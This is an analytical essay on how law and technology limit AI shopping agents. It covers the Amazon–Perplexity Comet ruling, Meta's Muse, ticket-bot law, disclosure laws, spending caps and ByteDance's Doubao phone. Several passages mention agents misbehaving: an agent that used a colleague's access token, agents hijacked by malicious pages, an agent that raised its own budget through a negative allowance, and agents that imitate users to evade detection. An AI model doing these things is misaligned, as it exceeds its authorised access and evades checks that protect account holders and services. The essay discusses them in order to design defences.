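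Neither side had a close precedent. Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at checkout without making Apple a visitor to the shop. It also cited a case in which a lower court found that BrandTotal's browser extension did not access Facebook's computers by copying data that Facebook had already sent to users. But the extension only recorded what people saw as they browsed, and Smith noted that the assistant appears to do more.

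### Reading a criminal law narrowly

The rule of lenity helped Perplexity. When a criminal statute is truly ambiguous, courts read it in the defendant's favour, so that nobody goes to prison for something the law didn't clearly forbid. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but its words have to mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. Doubt about what "access" means therefore counted against Amazon in its civil suit.

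Smith was also concerned about Comet's users. If Perplexity's access to Amazon's site was a crime, a customer who asked Comet to buy a kettle might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding that crime. He doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to that risk.

If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, the user's legal risk depends partly on having an account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that in *Van Buren* the Supreme Court limited "exceeding" authorised access to entering off-limits parts of a computer. Someone who looks at permitted information for an improper purpose doesn't commit the offence. By that reasoning, a customer who opens their own order history with a forbidden tool probably doesn't commit it either. This could change if Amazon closed the account and the customer found a way back in.

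The court treated the Californian law more briefly and less convincingly. That law defines access to include causing input to a computer, and also covers a person who causes someone else's computer to be accessed. A company whose servers choose each click could fit those words well. Smith accepted that the definition might be broader, but held that the user was still the one accessing the site.

### Why Power Ventures lost

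Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same court decided in 2016. Power ran a website that combined a person's contacts from several social networks. In one promotion, it offered rewards to users who invited friends, and it caused messages about the promotion to be sent within Facebook. Power continued after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter, and it lost the case.

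Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes the rule from that case as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords. The judges in 2016 compared the platform to a bank whose customer lends a friend the key to a safe deposit box. If the friend turns up with a shotgun, the bank can throw the friend out and forbid any return, despite the customer's permission.

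Chesney had applied this rule to Comet, and Amazon's refusals were at least as clear as Facebook's. Smith distinguished the Facebook case on the question of who accessed the computers. In 2016 the court had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and focused on whether it had permission. In the Comet case, the judges first asked who had accessed Amazon's computers and concluded that it was the user. Amazon's refusal to admit Perplexity therefore no longer settled the case.

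*Power Ventures* remains good law, so an operator that itself enters a platform's computers still can't rely on the user's consent after the platform has told it to stop. The ruling therefore gives operators a reason to keep the browser on the user's machine, where agents are also hardest to detect.

### Terms of service and other claims

The ruling is narrow. The judges were predicting from the evidence filed so far whether Amazon would win, not deciding the case. They limited the decision to "access" under the two computer laws and to Comet's behaviour on Amazon. Smith wrote that they were not creating a legal regime for agents and had not considered whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, such as in tort (the law of civil wrongs). Courts elsewhere in the United States can disagree.

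Smith added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms with users. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* predicts that platforms will turn to such terms and to technical blocks.

A shop's contract binds only those who agreed to it, namely its customers. If Amazon notices a customer using a banned agent, it can close that customer's account. Enforcing the same terms against an operator that never accepted them is harder. Amazon could claim that the operator induced customers to break their contracts, but it would have to show that the operator knew of the contract, acted to bring about the breach and caused harm. A company that advertises shopping on Amazon after receiving Amazon's letter would find it difficult to deny that it knew of the contract.

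Contract claims have worked against intermediaries. In 2021, a federal court in Texas ordered the travel site Kiwi.com to stop collecting and reselling Southwest Airlines fares, because Southwest was likely to prove a breach of its website's terms. But Kiwi.com used the site itself and ran a business on Southwest's data, so its case differs considerably from that of a browser that a customer uses to make a single purchase.

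An older claim is trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's property. In 2000, eBay used it to win an injunction against Bidder's Edge, an auction comparison site that sent eBay around 100,000 automated requests a day. California's highest court later held that the claim requires actual damage to the computer system or its operation. A few page requests from a customer's browser would hardly meet that standard, though a million agents doing the same task might.

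These claims could still disprove the premise that a limit binds only recognised agents, because an operator that lost in court might have to stop its product from using Amazon, whether or not Amazon could detect each visit. But Amazon needs an operator it can identify and sue. If someone runs OpenClaw at home, the customer may be the only person to sue, and Amazon would spend far more on a lawsuit over a small purchase, such as a kettle, than it could recover.

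### The case since August

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

On September 21, Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. The complaint also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that, as Constantin (2026) puts it in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, "its own servers contradicted". The appeal depended largely on where Perplexity's servers stood in the chain between the user and Amazon, so new evidence about them could matter a lot.

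Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended case. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. That would be consistent with the appeals ruling. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, then an employee who tries Comet there is a user, and a company is ordinarily responsible for what its employees do at work.

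On about December 1, the judge dismissed part of the case but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). Claims specific to those devices would make sense if the assistant works differently on them, for instance if more of the browsing happens on Perplexity's servers. The ruling means only that these claims could succeed if Amazon proves the facts, so Comet's legal position is still unsettled.

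### When the operator's computer makes the visit

Amazon's dispute with Meta concerns a different kind of agent, Muse, a personal agent that can shop. Meta launched it on September 8, 2026. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* describes Muse as running in a secure virtual machine and using the customer's stored credentials. That machine is probably in Meta's data centre. If so, one of Meta's computers contacts Amazon's servers directly.

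The fourth step of Smith's reasoning would then fail. Meta couldn't argue, as Perplexity did, that none of its computers ever reached Amazon. The case would look more like *Power Ventures*, which also involved a refusal. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta declined.

Meta could still argue that Muse is a tool and that the customer is the one using it. If someone rents a computer in a data centre and types every command, that person is surely the one visiting the shop, rather than the data centre's owner. Muse is harder to classify because Meta supplies both the computer and the system that chooses the clicks. American courts have reached different answers to a similar question in copyright law. In 2008, an appeals court held that customers made the copies when they used a cable company's remote video recorder. In 2014, the Supreme Court held that Aereo, which let customers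 watch television through small aerials on its premises, was itself performing the programmes.

A cloud operator therefore runs more legal risk under the CFAA than Perplexity did with Comet. The law would then treat two agents that do the same errand differently because of where the browser runs, though the user may notice no difference. The legal risk would also be greatest for the agents that a shop can most easily block. Amazon had already blocked Muse on September 20, even though it complains that Muse doesn't identify itself. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a pop-up saying that continued access by an unauthorised agent violated the terms they had agreed to.

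A more autonomous agent raises a problem about intention. Smith described Comet's assistant as relying on the user's direction as well as Perplexity's instructions. Suppose a user tells an agent in January to keep the kitchen in working order. In June the agent learns that the kettle has broken, chooses a shop the user has never mentioned and places an order. The user wanted a working kitchen, but neither the user nor the operator decided to enter that shop's computers. The CFAA requires intentional access by a person, so a court that still treated the agent as a tool might find that nobody had the necessary intention.

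That result seems tolerable for a kettle, but it is more troubling if the agent finds and uses a colleague's access token, as Anthropic's model did. The access is then plainly unauthorised, but the user didn't ask for it and the operator didn't want it. Treating the user as the one who accessed the system would blame someone who knew nothing about it, while treating the agent as a mere tool could leave the colleague without a claim under the hacking law. A claim that the operator was careless would fit better. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the August ruling means only that a developer isn't automatically responsible for what its agent does.

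### Should a user's agent have to declare itself?

Perplexity and its supporters argue that a person may use any browser to visit a shop, and that the assistant is a feature of the browser. Perplexity's spokesperson spoke of "the right of internet users to choose whatever AI they want". Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined EFF's brief.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a separate brief. The ACLU had earlier represented researchers who planned to use fictitious accounts to test job sites for discrimination, and who feared prosecution because the sites' terms prohibited such accounts. A general duty to disclose the use of software would also hinder these tests, because a site could block the tester or discriminate less during the test.

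Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps that deal with restaurants and travel agencies that deal with airlines. Its spokesperson said that such businesses should "operate openly" and respect a company's decision on whether to take part. According to Digital Trends, Amazon says that its own agent for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out, which is what Amazon asks of others. The National Retail Federation and Airlines for America, the trade groups for shops and airlines, also filed briefs, as did two groups of publishers. Airlines have long fought travel sites over who may sell their tickets and on what terms.

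The comparison with delivery apps is only partly right. A delivery app is a business that takes orders from many people and sends them to the restaurant, which has to deal with the app when food is late. Comet's user deals with Amazon through their own account. Muse is closer to the delivery app, because Meta runs the computer and stores the credentials.

Amazon's statement also combines two demands, that an agent identify itself and that it leave when told to. Someone could accept the first without the second. A bank, for example, might want to know that software is making a transfer so that it can look for signs of fraud, without wanting to stop the transfer. But the two demands are hard to separate in this dispute, because Amazon would use the identifying string to block the assistant. Perplexity's refusal to identify its assistant was therefore also a way to keep its customers' access.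 A duty to identify agents would be easier to defend if a shop could refuse an identified agent only for good reasons, which is roughly what Pattison and colleagues propose.

Security is Amazon's strongest reason for wanting to know, since a malicious page can take control of an agent that can act freely in a customer's account. But Amazon's evidence in this case was weak. Perplexity said that Amazon's own expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks and that Perplexity had since dealt with them. Only one of the risks the expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Amazon also argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. Smith found that harm too abstract and doubted that users would blame the assistant much after choosing to use it.

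Both companies have money at stake. Perplexity says that Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertisements. Amazon complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, which could harm customers as well as Amazon's income. A financial motive doesn't make either company wrong about disclosure, but Amazon would gain from a duty to disclose even if it made nobody safer.

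### Disclosure laws protect people, not servers

Several laws already require AI systems to identify themselves, but they were mostly written for chatbots that talk to people.

| Law | Who must disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The system's provider, through its design | People who interact with the system directly, unless it is obvious |
| California's bot law | Anyone who uses a bot to deceive another person about a sale or a vote | The person the bot deals with |
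| Utah's AI law | Businesses that sell to consumers | Consumers who clearly ask |
| Maine's chatbot law | Anyone who uses a chatbot in trade with consumers | Consumers who could take it for a human |
| China's labelling rules | Services that generate or spread AI content | People who see or hear the content |

The European duty took effect on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed delaying parts of the Act, including a duty in the same article to mark AI-generated content, but not the duty to inform people. An agent that opens a live chat with a shop's employee may well have to reveal that it is an AI. The duty doesn't cover the page requests the agent sends to the shop's server, because a server isn't a natural person.

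California's law, in force since July 2019, comes closer because its definition of a person includes companies, so a bot could in principle deceive Amazon. But the law requires an intent to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication, and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. An agent that orders a kettle and pays for it hasn't deceived Amazon about the order. The law also defines a bot as an account in which substantially all the actions are automated, which wouldn't describe the account of a customer who uses an agent for one visit in ten.

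The laws in Utah and Maine protect consumers from businesses, but here the consumer is the one using the agent. China's labeling rules, in force since September 2025, cover generated text, images, sound and video, so a product review written by an agent would need a label but the agent's click on the order button wouldn't.

None of these laws would require Comet to tell Amazon's server that the assistant is on, and Britain has no general AI statute that would. In February 2026, the American standards agency NIST asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. Such guidance could help companies that want to cooperate, but it wouldn't bind Perplexity.

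### Ticket bots

In 2016, the United States passed a law against one kind of automated shopping, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act. It applies to tickets for public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. The Act prohibits bypassing a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or to protect its rules on the order in which people buy. It also prohibits anyone from selling tickets that they knew, or should have known, were obtained that way.

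Despite its name, the Act doesn't require software to identify itself, and its main prohibition doesn't mention bots. A person who used fifty accounts by hand to get around a limit could also violate the Act. The ticket seller doesn't have to prove that an agent made the purchase.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act along with the states, brought its first cases in January 2021, more than four years after Congress passed it. The FTC accused three New York ticket brokers of using automated software, hidden network addresses and hundreds of fake accounts. The settlements came to more than $31 million, but the brokers paid only about $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest.

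The FTC brought no further cases under the Act until August 2025, when it sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, alleging that the company and its affiliates had used thousands of accounts to buy at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in about 14 months. For one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six tickets, the complaint describes 49 accounts that bought 273 tickets. That averages fewer than six per account, so checking each account separately might not have revealed that the limit had been exceeded. A month later the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, alleging among other things that they had knowingly let brokers exceed the limits.

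Judging by the record, the Act can reach large resellers, who leave years of purchases for investigators to examine, though it rarely did so in its first nine years. It gives a ticket seller little help against 10,000 fans who each send an agent to buy one ticket. An agent can comply with the Act by staying within the posted limit and not bypassing any security measure. If the agent solves a CAPTCHA that the seller uses to keep the queue fair, the seller could argue that it bypassed a security measure, but the FTC would be unlikely to pursue a fan over one seat. Britain's 2018 rules wouldn't cover that fan, because they make it a crime to use software to buy more tickets than the limit allows only when the aim is financial gain.

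## Limits that apply whether or not the actor is an agent

The purchase limits that the BOTS Act protects are agent-neutral limits, which apply to every account or transaction whether a person or an agent is acting.

The argument against agent-specific limits rests on the premise that they bind only traffic the service has classified as an agent's. A limit that applies to everyone needs no classification, so the argument doesn't apply to it. If a shop lets each account buy two kettles a day, its server only has to count the kettles each account buys. An agent gains nothing by hiding that it is an agent, and the shop can't mistake a customer for an agent because it doesn't try to tell them apart.

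Pattison and colleagues reach a similar rule by asking what a user is entitled to delegate. They argue that an agent should have its user's access, "subject to limits that the user would also be constrained by". Delegating a task would then not change what the user may do.

The drawback is that the limit restricts people too, including the customer who needs three kettles for an office. It also can't serve a purpose specific to agents. Pattison and colleagues accept that support groups and some other forums may want to remain places for people, but a limit of ten posts a day for every member wouldn't keep an agent out.

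### Caps, delays, approvers, prices and liability

A cap restricts how much an account may do in one transaction or over a period. The US Treasury, for example, sells each person at most $10,000 of electronic Series I savings bonds a year, and the same limit applies when an agent buys for that person.

A $1,000 daily cap that resets at midnight allows a $1,000 payment at 11:59 pm and another two minutes later. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, avoids this by checking each payment against rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. A cap also fails to constrain an agent that can raise it, which may be possible when a bank lets customers change their limits in its app. AESP requires a person to authorise any change that gives an agent more freedom. But it approves a payment that satisfies any one of the user's policies, so a generous policy for emergencies can allow a payment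 that a strict policy for groceries would block.

A delay gives someone time to stop an irreversible act. When an iPhone with Stolen Device Protection turned on is away from familiar places, anyone changing the Apple account password must pass a face or fingerprint scan, wait an hour and pass a second scan. An agent can wait out the hour, so the delay helps only if the account holder hears about the request. If the warning about the request goes to an inbox that the agent manages, the account holder may never see it.

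Many companies require a second employee to approve a large bank transfer. Blackburn and colleagues apply the same approval rules whether a finance director or an agent starts the payment. They point out that two people can approve what they see on a screen while a different payment file goes to the bank. The second approver also has to be independent. If both employees have agents working in their sessions, the same model may propose the payment and then approve it. *Concordat* (2026), which describes software for building agents, lets a model request certain steps but leaves the decision to an "approver", a function supplied by the application's developer. A careless developer could supply one that approves every request.

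Websites can limit heavy use by requiring all visitors to do some computation, whether they are people or agents. Some open-source projects protect their websites with Anubis, a free program that makes a visitor's browser complete a short calculation before it opens the page. One visitor barely notices, but someone who starts a million new sessions has to run a million calculations.

A site can also charge money. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query may cause 20 times as much traffic as a person. At an invented price of a tenth of a cent per page, a person who opens 10 pages would pay one cent, and an agent that opens 200 would pay 20 cents. The site wouldn't need to know which visitor was the agent. Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl scheme, which Bandara and colleagues discuss, charges AI crawlers, so it has to recognise them. Bandara and colleagues propose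 instead selling subscriptions priced by how much text a reader's agent takes, rather than how many pages it views.

*Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025) proposes making agents solve puzzles that take a model a lot of computing time but that a site can create and check with very little. The puzzles also have to be varied and difficult enough that hiring low-paid people to solve them is impractical. Puzzles that hard would probably turn away ordinary shoppers too, so they suit a route meant for agents better than a shop's front page.

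Liability makes the account holder pay, after the event, for what happens in the account. Under American rules on electronic transfers, a customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days usually loses at most $50. But if the customer gave someone the password, the rules generally treat that person's transfers as authorised until the customer tells the bank that they no longer are. Regulators wrote this rule with human helpers in mind, and how it applies to an AI agent is unclear. A similar rule for agents would give users a strong reason to be careful about which ones they let in. But it would do little to restrain a user with an empty account, or to recover more money than the user has.

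### Limits set for people may be too loose for agents

A limit designed for people often relies on them getting tired, sleeping and having other things to do. If a shop allows each account ten pages a minute, a keen customer who browses for two hours a day can open 1,200 pages in that time, while an agent that runs all day can open 14,400.

The shop can correct this by adding a cap of 1,500 pages a day. The agent can then open at most a quarter more pages than the most active customer, and hardly any customer will notice the cap.

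Large numbers of agents are harder to deal with. On a typical day, 50,000 of the shop's million customers might visit and open 20 pages each, a million pages in total. If every customer had an agent that used its full daily allowance, the total would be 1.5 billion. To keep the total within a million, the shop would have to cap each account at one page a day, which would make the site useless. The original cap worked because almost nobody came near it. Charging per page would work better, since the extra traffic would at least bring in money for more servers.

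A cap also doesn't change who gets served first, so fast agents could still buy every seat at a concert without exceeding a ticket limit. The seller could accept requests for a whole day and then draw the winners at random, as Wimbledon does for many of its tickets. Speed would no longer matter, and the seller still wouldn't need to know who had used an agent.

### Ten million dollars under a thousand-dollar cap

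If a bank limits each account to $1,000 of transfers a day, an agent that malfunctions in one account can lose its user at most $1,000 that day. But if agents in 10,000 accounts act together, they can move

10,000 × $1,000 = $10,000,000

a day without any account exceeding its cap.

The accounts might all belong to one criminal, or to 10,000 honest customers whose agents have read the same malicious page. The transfers might also be unplanned, because agents that run on the same model may respond to the same news in the same way.

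To catch this, the bank would have to look at totals across accounts, and the choice of totals matters. If its customers normally transfer $200 million a day, another $10 million is a rise of 5%, which could easily be an ordinary payday. If all the money goes to a company that usually receives $50,000 a day, that company's receipts rise about two hundredfold, and a bank checking totals by recipient should notice at once. But if the agents divide the money among 5,000 recipients, each gets only $2,000, and the bank may miss the pattern again.

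The bank would therefore need to link accounts in other ways, such as by shared devices or by transfers that repeatedly happen within the same few seconds. It would also need a limit for the linked group and the power to hold payments while someone investigates, since an alert is of little use after the $10 million has gone. If the accounts are spread evenly over 20 banks, each bank sees only $500,000, so the banks would have to share customer data.

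Aggregate monitoring thus brings back a form of classification. The bank no longer has to judge whether an agent is acting, but it does have to judge whether activity on separate accounts is coordinated, and it can get that wrong. For example, hundreds of parents may pay for a school trip in the hour before the deadline, which could look like coordination. Aggregate monitoring also intrudes more on privacy than a simple cap, which needs no information about how one customer relates to another. Personhood credentials would help where one person holds many accounts, but not where 10,000 real customers each have one account.

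A developer who starts all the agents can control their total spending much more easily. In *Concordat*, when an agent passes work to another, the software takes the second agent's allowance out of the first agent's budget. An agent with $1,000 could start 10,000 others with ten cents each, but together they could spend no more than $1,000. This only works if the arithmetic is right. An early version let an agent increase its own budget by giving another agent a negative allowance, which the developers fixed in the next version. The method can't link agents that 10,000 customers have started separately, but an operator that runs all of those agents could limit their total spending.

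### Rules enforced before a request leaves

A limit at the source is one that the operator, the model provider, the browser or the phone's operating system enforces before a request reaches the service. Whoever enforces it doesn't have to work out from pointer movements whether an agent is acting. A phone's operating system, for example, can track which taps came from its assistant and which from the screen.

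Some companies already control their spending on AI this way. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that routes employees' requests to several AI providers. In one example rule, the gateway emails an employee who has used 90% of a monthly allowance and blocks further requests at 100%. New rules are on by default, because nothing would warn the company if someone forgot to enable a cap. The gateway limits spending on models rather than agents' purchases, but an agent that can't reach its model soon stops. Employees can avoid the gateway by using a personal laptop and a private subscription.

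### The Doubao phone

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has had to work out such limits in public. On December 1, 2025, it and the manufacturer ZTE launched the Nubia M153, a prototype phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built in. Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the assistant compared prices across rival shopping apps and booked restaurants. According to *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025), the assistant had INJECT_EVENTS, a permission that phone makers normally reserve for their own system software. This let it read the screen and simulate taps in any app, including apps where the user was already logged in.

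Other companies' apps reacted within days. WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, logged some users out with a warning about an abnormal login environment. WeChat said it had taken no deliberate action and its security controls might have been triggered. Two large banks' apps told users to switch the assistant off before continuing. According to 聯合新聞網's *陸AI系統級控制權開打 騰訊、阿里禁豆包AI手機登錄*, several apps from the e-commerce company Alibaba refused logins on the phone even when the user opened them by hand.

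Sacks (2026) writes in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that the banks found it impossible to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. This is compatible with the pop-up warnings, because an app may detect that the assistant is running without being able to identify which taps it made. Such an app can only allow or block the whole phone, and blocking the phone also shuts out its owner.

ByteDance could restrict its assistant more selectively. It said early on that the assistant wouldn't make payments or verify the user's identity. On December 5, it announced that the assistant would also do less in banking and payment apps, stop playing certain competitive games and stop collecting some of the points and rewards that apps offer their users (China Daily, 2025).

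A consumer version followed in September 2026, with the ability to operate apps still in beta, according to Global Times' *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*. ByteDance also published a set of rules called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). 罗 (2026) explains in *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名* that developers can use these rules to keep the assistant out of an app altogether or forbid particular operations, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content.

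The default changed after 30 days. 萬, in *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入*, reports that at first the assistant would in principle operate only apps that had agreed. From October 14, ByteDance began opening up apps that hadn't refused, according to their level of risk. By then more than 150 had refused, including WeChat, Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the AI chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi. (Counts range from 151 to 155.)

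吕 (2026) reports in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* that people can still open the apps that refuse the agent by hand. This is a clear improvement on December, when some apps shut out the owner along with the agent. But 吕 also mentions that the Tencent game *Honor of Kings* had forced out some users of the newer phone.

On October 21, ByteDance barred the assistant from financial apps instead of leaving the decision to each app. Zaobao's *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力* cites people in the industry who worry that an assistant that reads the screen may see verification codes, and that a mistaken transfer can be hard to reverse. There are also no settled rules on whether the bank, the user or the technology company should bear the loss, so account-holder liability can't do much to guide behaviour.

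The companies had commercial as well as security motives for refusing. 萬 points out that ByteDance has its own advertising and shopping businesses, so rivals that let its assistant in would be helping a competitor. Several of them accept agents on other terms. WeChat lets assistants from some phone makers use certain functions through an authorised connection (聯合新聞網's *不願讓AI操作 豆包手機遭逾百款App拒絕*). ByteDance's newer assistant, Xiaodou, offers a connection to the map service Amap, even though Amap's app is on Doubao's refusal list (聯合新聞網's *字節跳動推出小豆搶奪個人AI入口*). These companies seem to object mainly to an agent that operates their apps through the screen, where they have little control over it.

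The case shows that an operator can restrict an agent inside a person's account without restricting the person. But ByteDance made its first big concessions only after popular apps had locked out its phones, and few people in China would buy a phone that can't run WeChat. The limit at the source therefore depended partly on a threat from the services. It is also hard to know how strictly the assistant keeps to the list, because the news reports rely largely on ByteDance's own announcements.

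### Agents that no company controls

ByteDance's list applies to the two Nubia phones that carry the assistant, so it has no effect on someone who runs OpenClaw on a laptop. If that person also uses a model that anyone can download, no model provider can refuse a request, and the user can delete any list of forbidden sites from the agent's own files. Pattison and colleagues add that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex let people set up their own agents with less technical skill than before.

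Many people who run the agent software themselves still rent the model from a company, which receives the text and screenshots the agent sends. That company could decline to help with a task such as a bank transfer, although the user could then switch to another provider.

Phone makers are better placed than most to limit agents, because they can deny INJECT_EVENTS to any app they haven't approved. A user therefore can't give a self-run agent Doubao's powers just by installing it. However, phones also have accessibility services, which let disabled people operate apps without touching the screen. Sacks describes a Chinese study of six phones whose AI agents used these services to read everything on the screen and perform operations without notifying the user. A phone maker that blocked apps from using these services would also disable tools that some people need to use a phone at all. Desktop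 computers are even more open, since their owners can usually install whatever software they like.

### Seven limits compared

In the table, a limit "binds" if it makes the agent follow the service's rule even when whoever directs the agent would rather ignore that rule. The columns are the three kinds of use defined earlier, which differ in whether the user and the service have consented.

| Limit | Permitted delegation | Undisclosed delegation | Unauthorised use |
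|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration and signing | Binds if the agent keeps to the approved route | Binds only if the agent still identifies itself | Binds only if a copied credential is useless without the right agent's key |
| Behavioural detection | Binds if the service can separate the agent's steps from the user's | Binds if the agent is recognisable and the service accepts some false positives | Binds on the same conditions, and more easily if the account's past behaviour looks different |
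| CAPTCHA | Binds if the agent can't solve it, until the user does | Doesn't bind if the user is willing to solve it | Binds if the agent can't solve it or find a person who will |
| Personhood credential | Binds the number of accounts, if every account needs one | Binds the number of accounts, but not what the agent does in them | Doesn't bind in a session that is already open |
| Presence check | Binds if it covers the exact act and the user reads the request | Doesn't bind if the user is willing to pass it | Binds if it covers the exact act and the account holder refuses |
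| Agent-neutral cap | Binds each account, and the total only if the service links accounts | Binds each account, and the total only if the service links accounts | Binds the loss from each account, if the agent can't raise the cap |
| Limit at the source | Binds if the operator enforces the agreed terms | Binds if the operator or device maker enforces it and the user can't switch agents | Binds if it keeps other people's credentials out of the agent's reach |

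Presence checks differ most between the last two columns, because a willing user will touch the sensor for the agent, while a stranger has no reason to. So a bank worried about theft and a shop that wants to ban agents could test the same check and correctly reach opposite conclusions.

The agent-neutral cap is the only limit that restrains an agent in one account without anyone having to cooperate or recognise the agent. But it controls only the amount, so a cap of two kettles a day doesn't help a shop that wants only people to choose its kettles.

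### An agent that imitates its user perfectly

If an agent's clicks, pauses and choices have exactly the same distribution as its user's, the total variation distance between the two is zero, and behavioural detection can do no better than guessing. A CAPTCHA that lets the user through also lets the agent through. The other five rows of the table stay the same because none of them depends on how the agent behaves. For example, an agent that imitates the way its user touches a phone still has no finger to put on the fingerprint sensor.

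If a housemate's agent used an account without permission and behaved exactly like the housemate, the shop might still notice that the account holder's habits seemed to have suddenly changed. It would notice nothing if the agent had learned to imitate the account holder.

An agent that imitates its user perfectly also loses much of its advantage. If the user browses for two hours in the evening and buys one kettle every few years, the agent has to do the same and can't work through the night. A cap loose enough for people is therefore about right for this agent. Even a detector that never catches such an agent can be useful, because an agent has to slow down to its user's pace to stay hidden. In the earlier example, that cuts the agent from 14,400 pages a day to 1,200.

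Some of the harm remains even when an agent behaves exactly like a person. A publisher whose advertisers pay to reach people loses the advertising value of every page the agent reads. And 10,000 such agents, each in a different person's account, could still act together on the same afternoon.

### When most visitors are agents

If agents become the majority, the problem is instead the agents that a detector misses. Suppose again that there are a million sessions, but 900,000 come from agents, and the detector catches 95% of agent sessions and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It flags 855,000 agent sessions and only 1,000 human ones, so a flag is almost always right. But it also misses 45,000 agent sessions and correctly passes 99,000 human ones, so nearly a third of the sessions that appear human come from agents.

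A service might then reverse its default and treat every visitor as an agent unless they show otherwise. An agent would no longer benefit from staying undeclared, because it would face the agent limits anyway, and a signature could get it better treatment than an unknown visitor receives. The first premise of the argument against agent-specific limits would no longer hold, since the limits would apply to all traffic that the service hadn't classified as human.

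Users would instead try to get the human exemption for their agents by showing a personhood credential and then handing over the session. The more generous the exemption, the more users would do this. A service could reduce the problem by attaching the exemption to single acts instead of whole sessions. For instance, it could lift a spending cap for one payment that the user approves with a fingerprint, though the agent might still have chosen what to buy.

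Mistakes would also become more serious for people. Someone who has no credential, or who can't use a fingerprint sensor, would be treated as an agent on every visit. If a service blocks agents by default, these people would lose access to it. The rate limits that Bandara and colleagues propose would affect them much less severely. Lee and Elmore describe a gentler tool that Cloudflare planned for late 2026, a queue that controls the flow of useful agents, such as those shopping for a user, without turning them away.

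If the queue moved quickly enough, most people buying a kettle wouldn't bother to prove that they were human. The shop would then apply one rule to nearly all of its visitors, and would have to base it on the total traffic and spending it could handle rather than on the habits of human customers.
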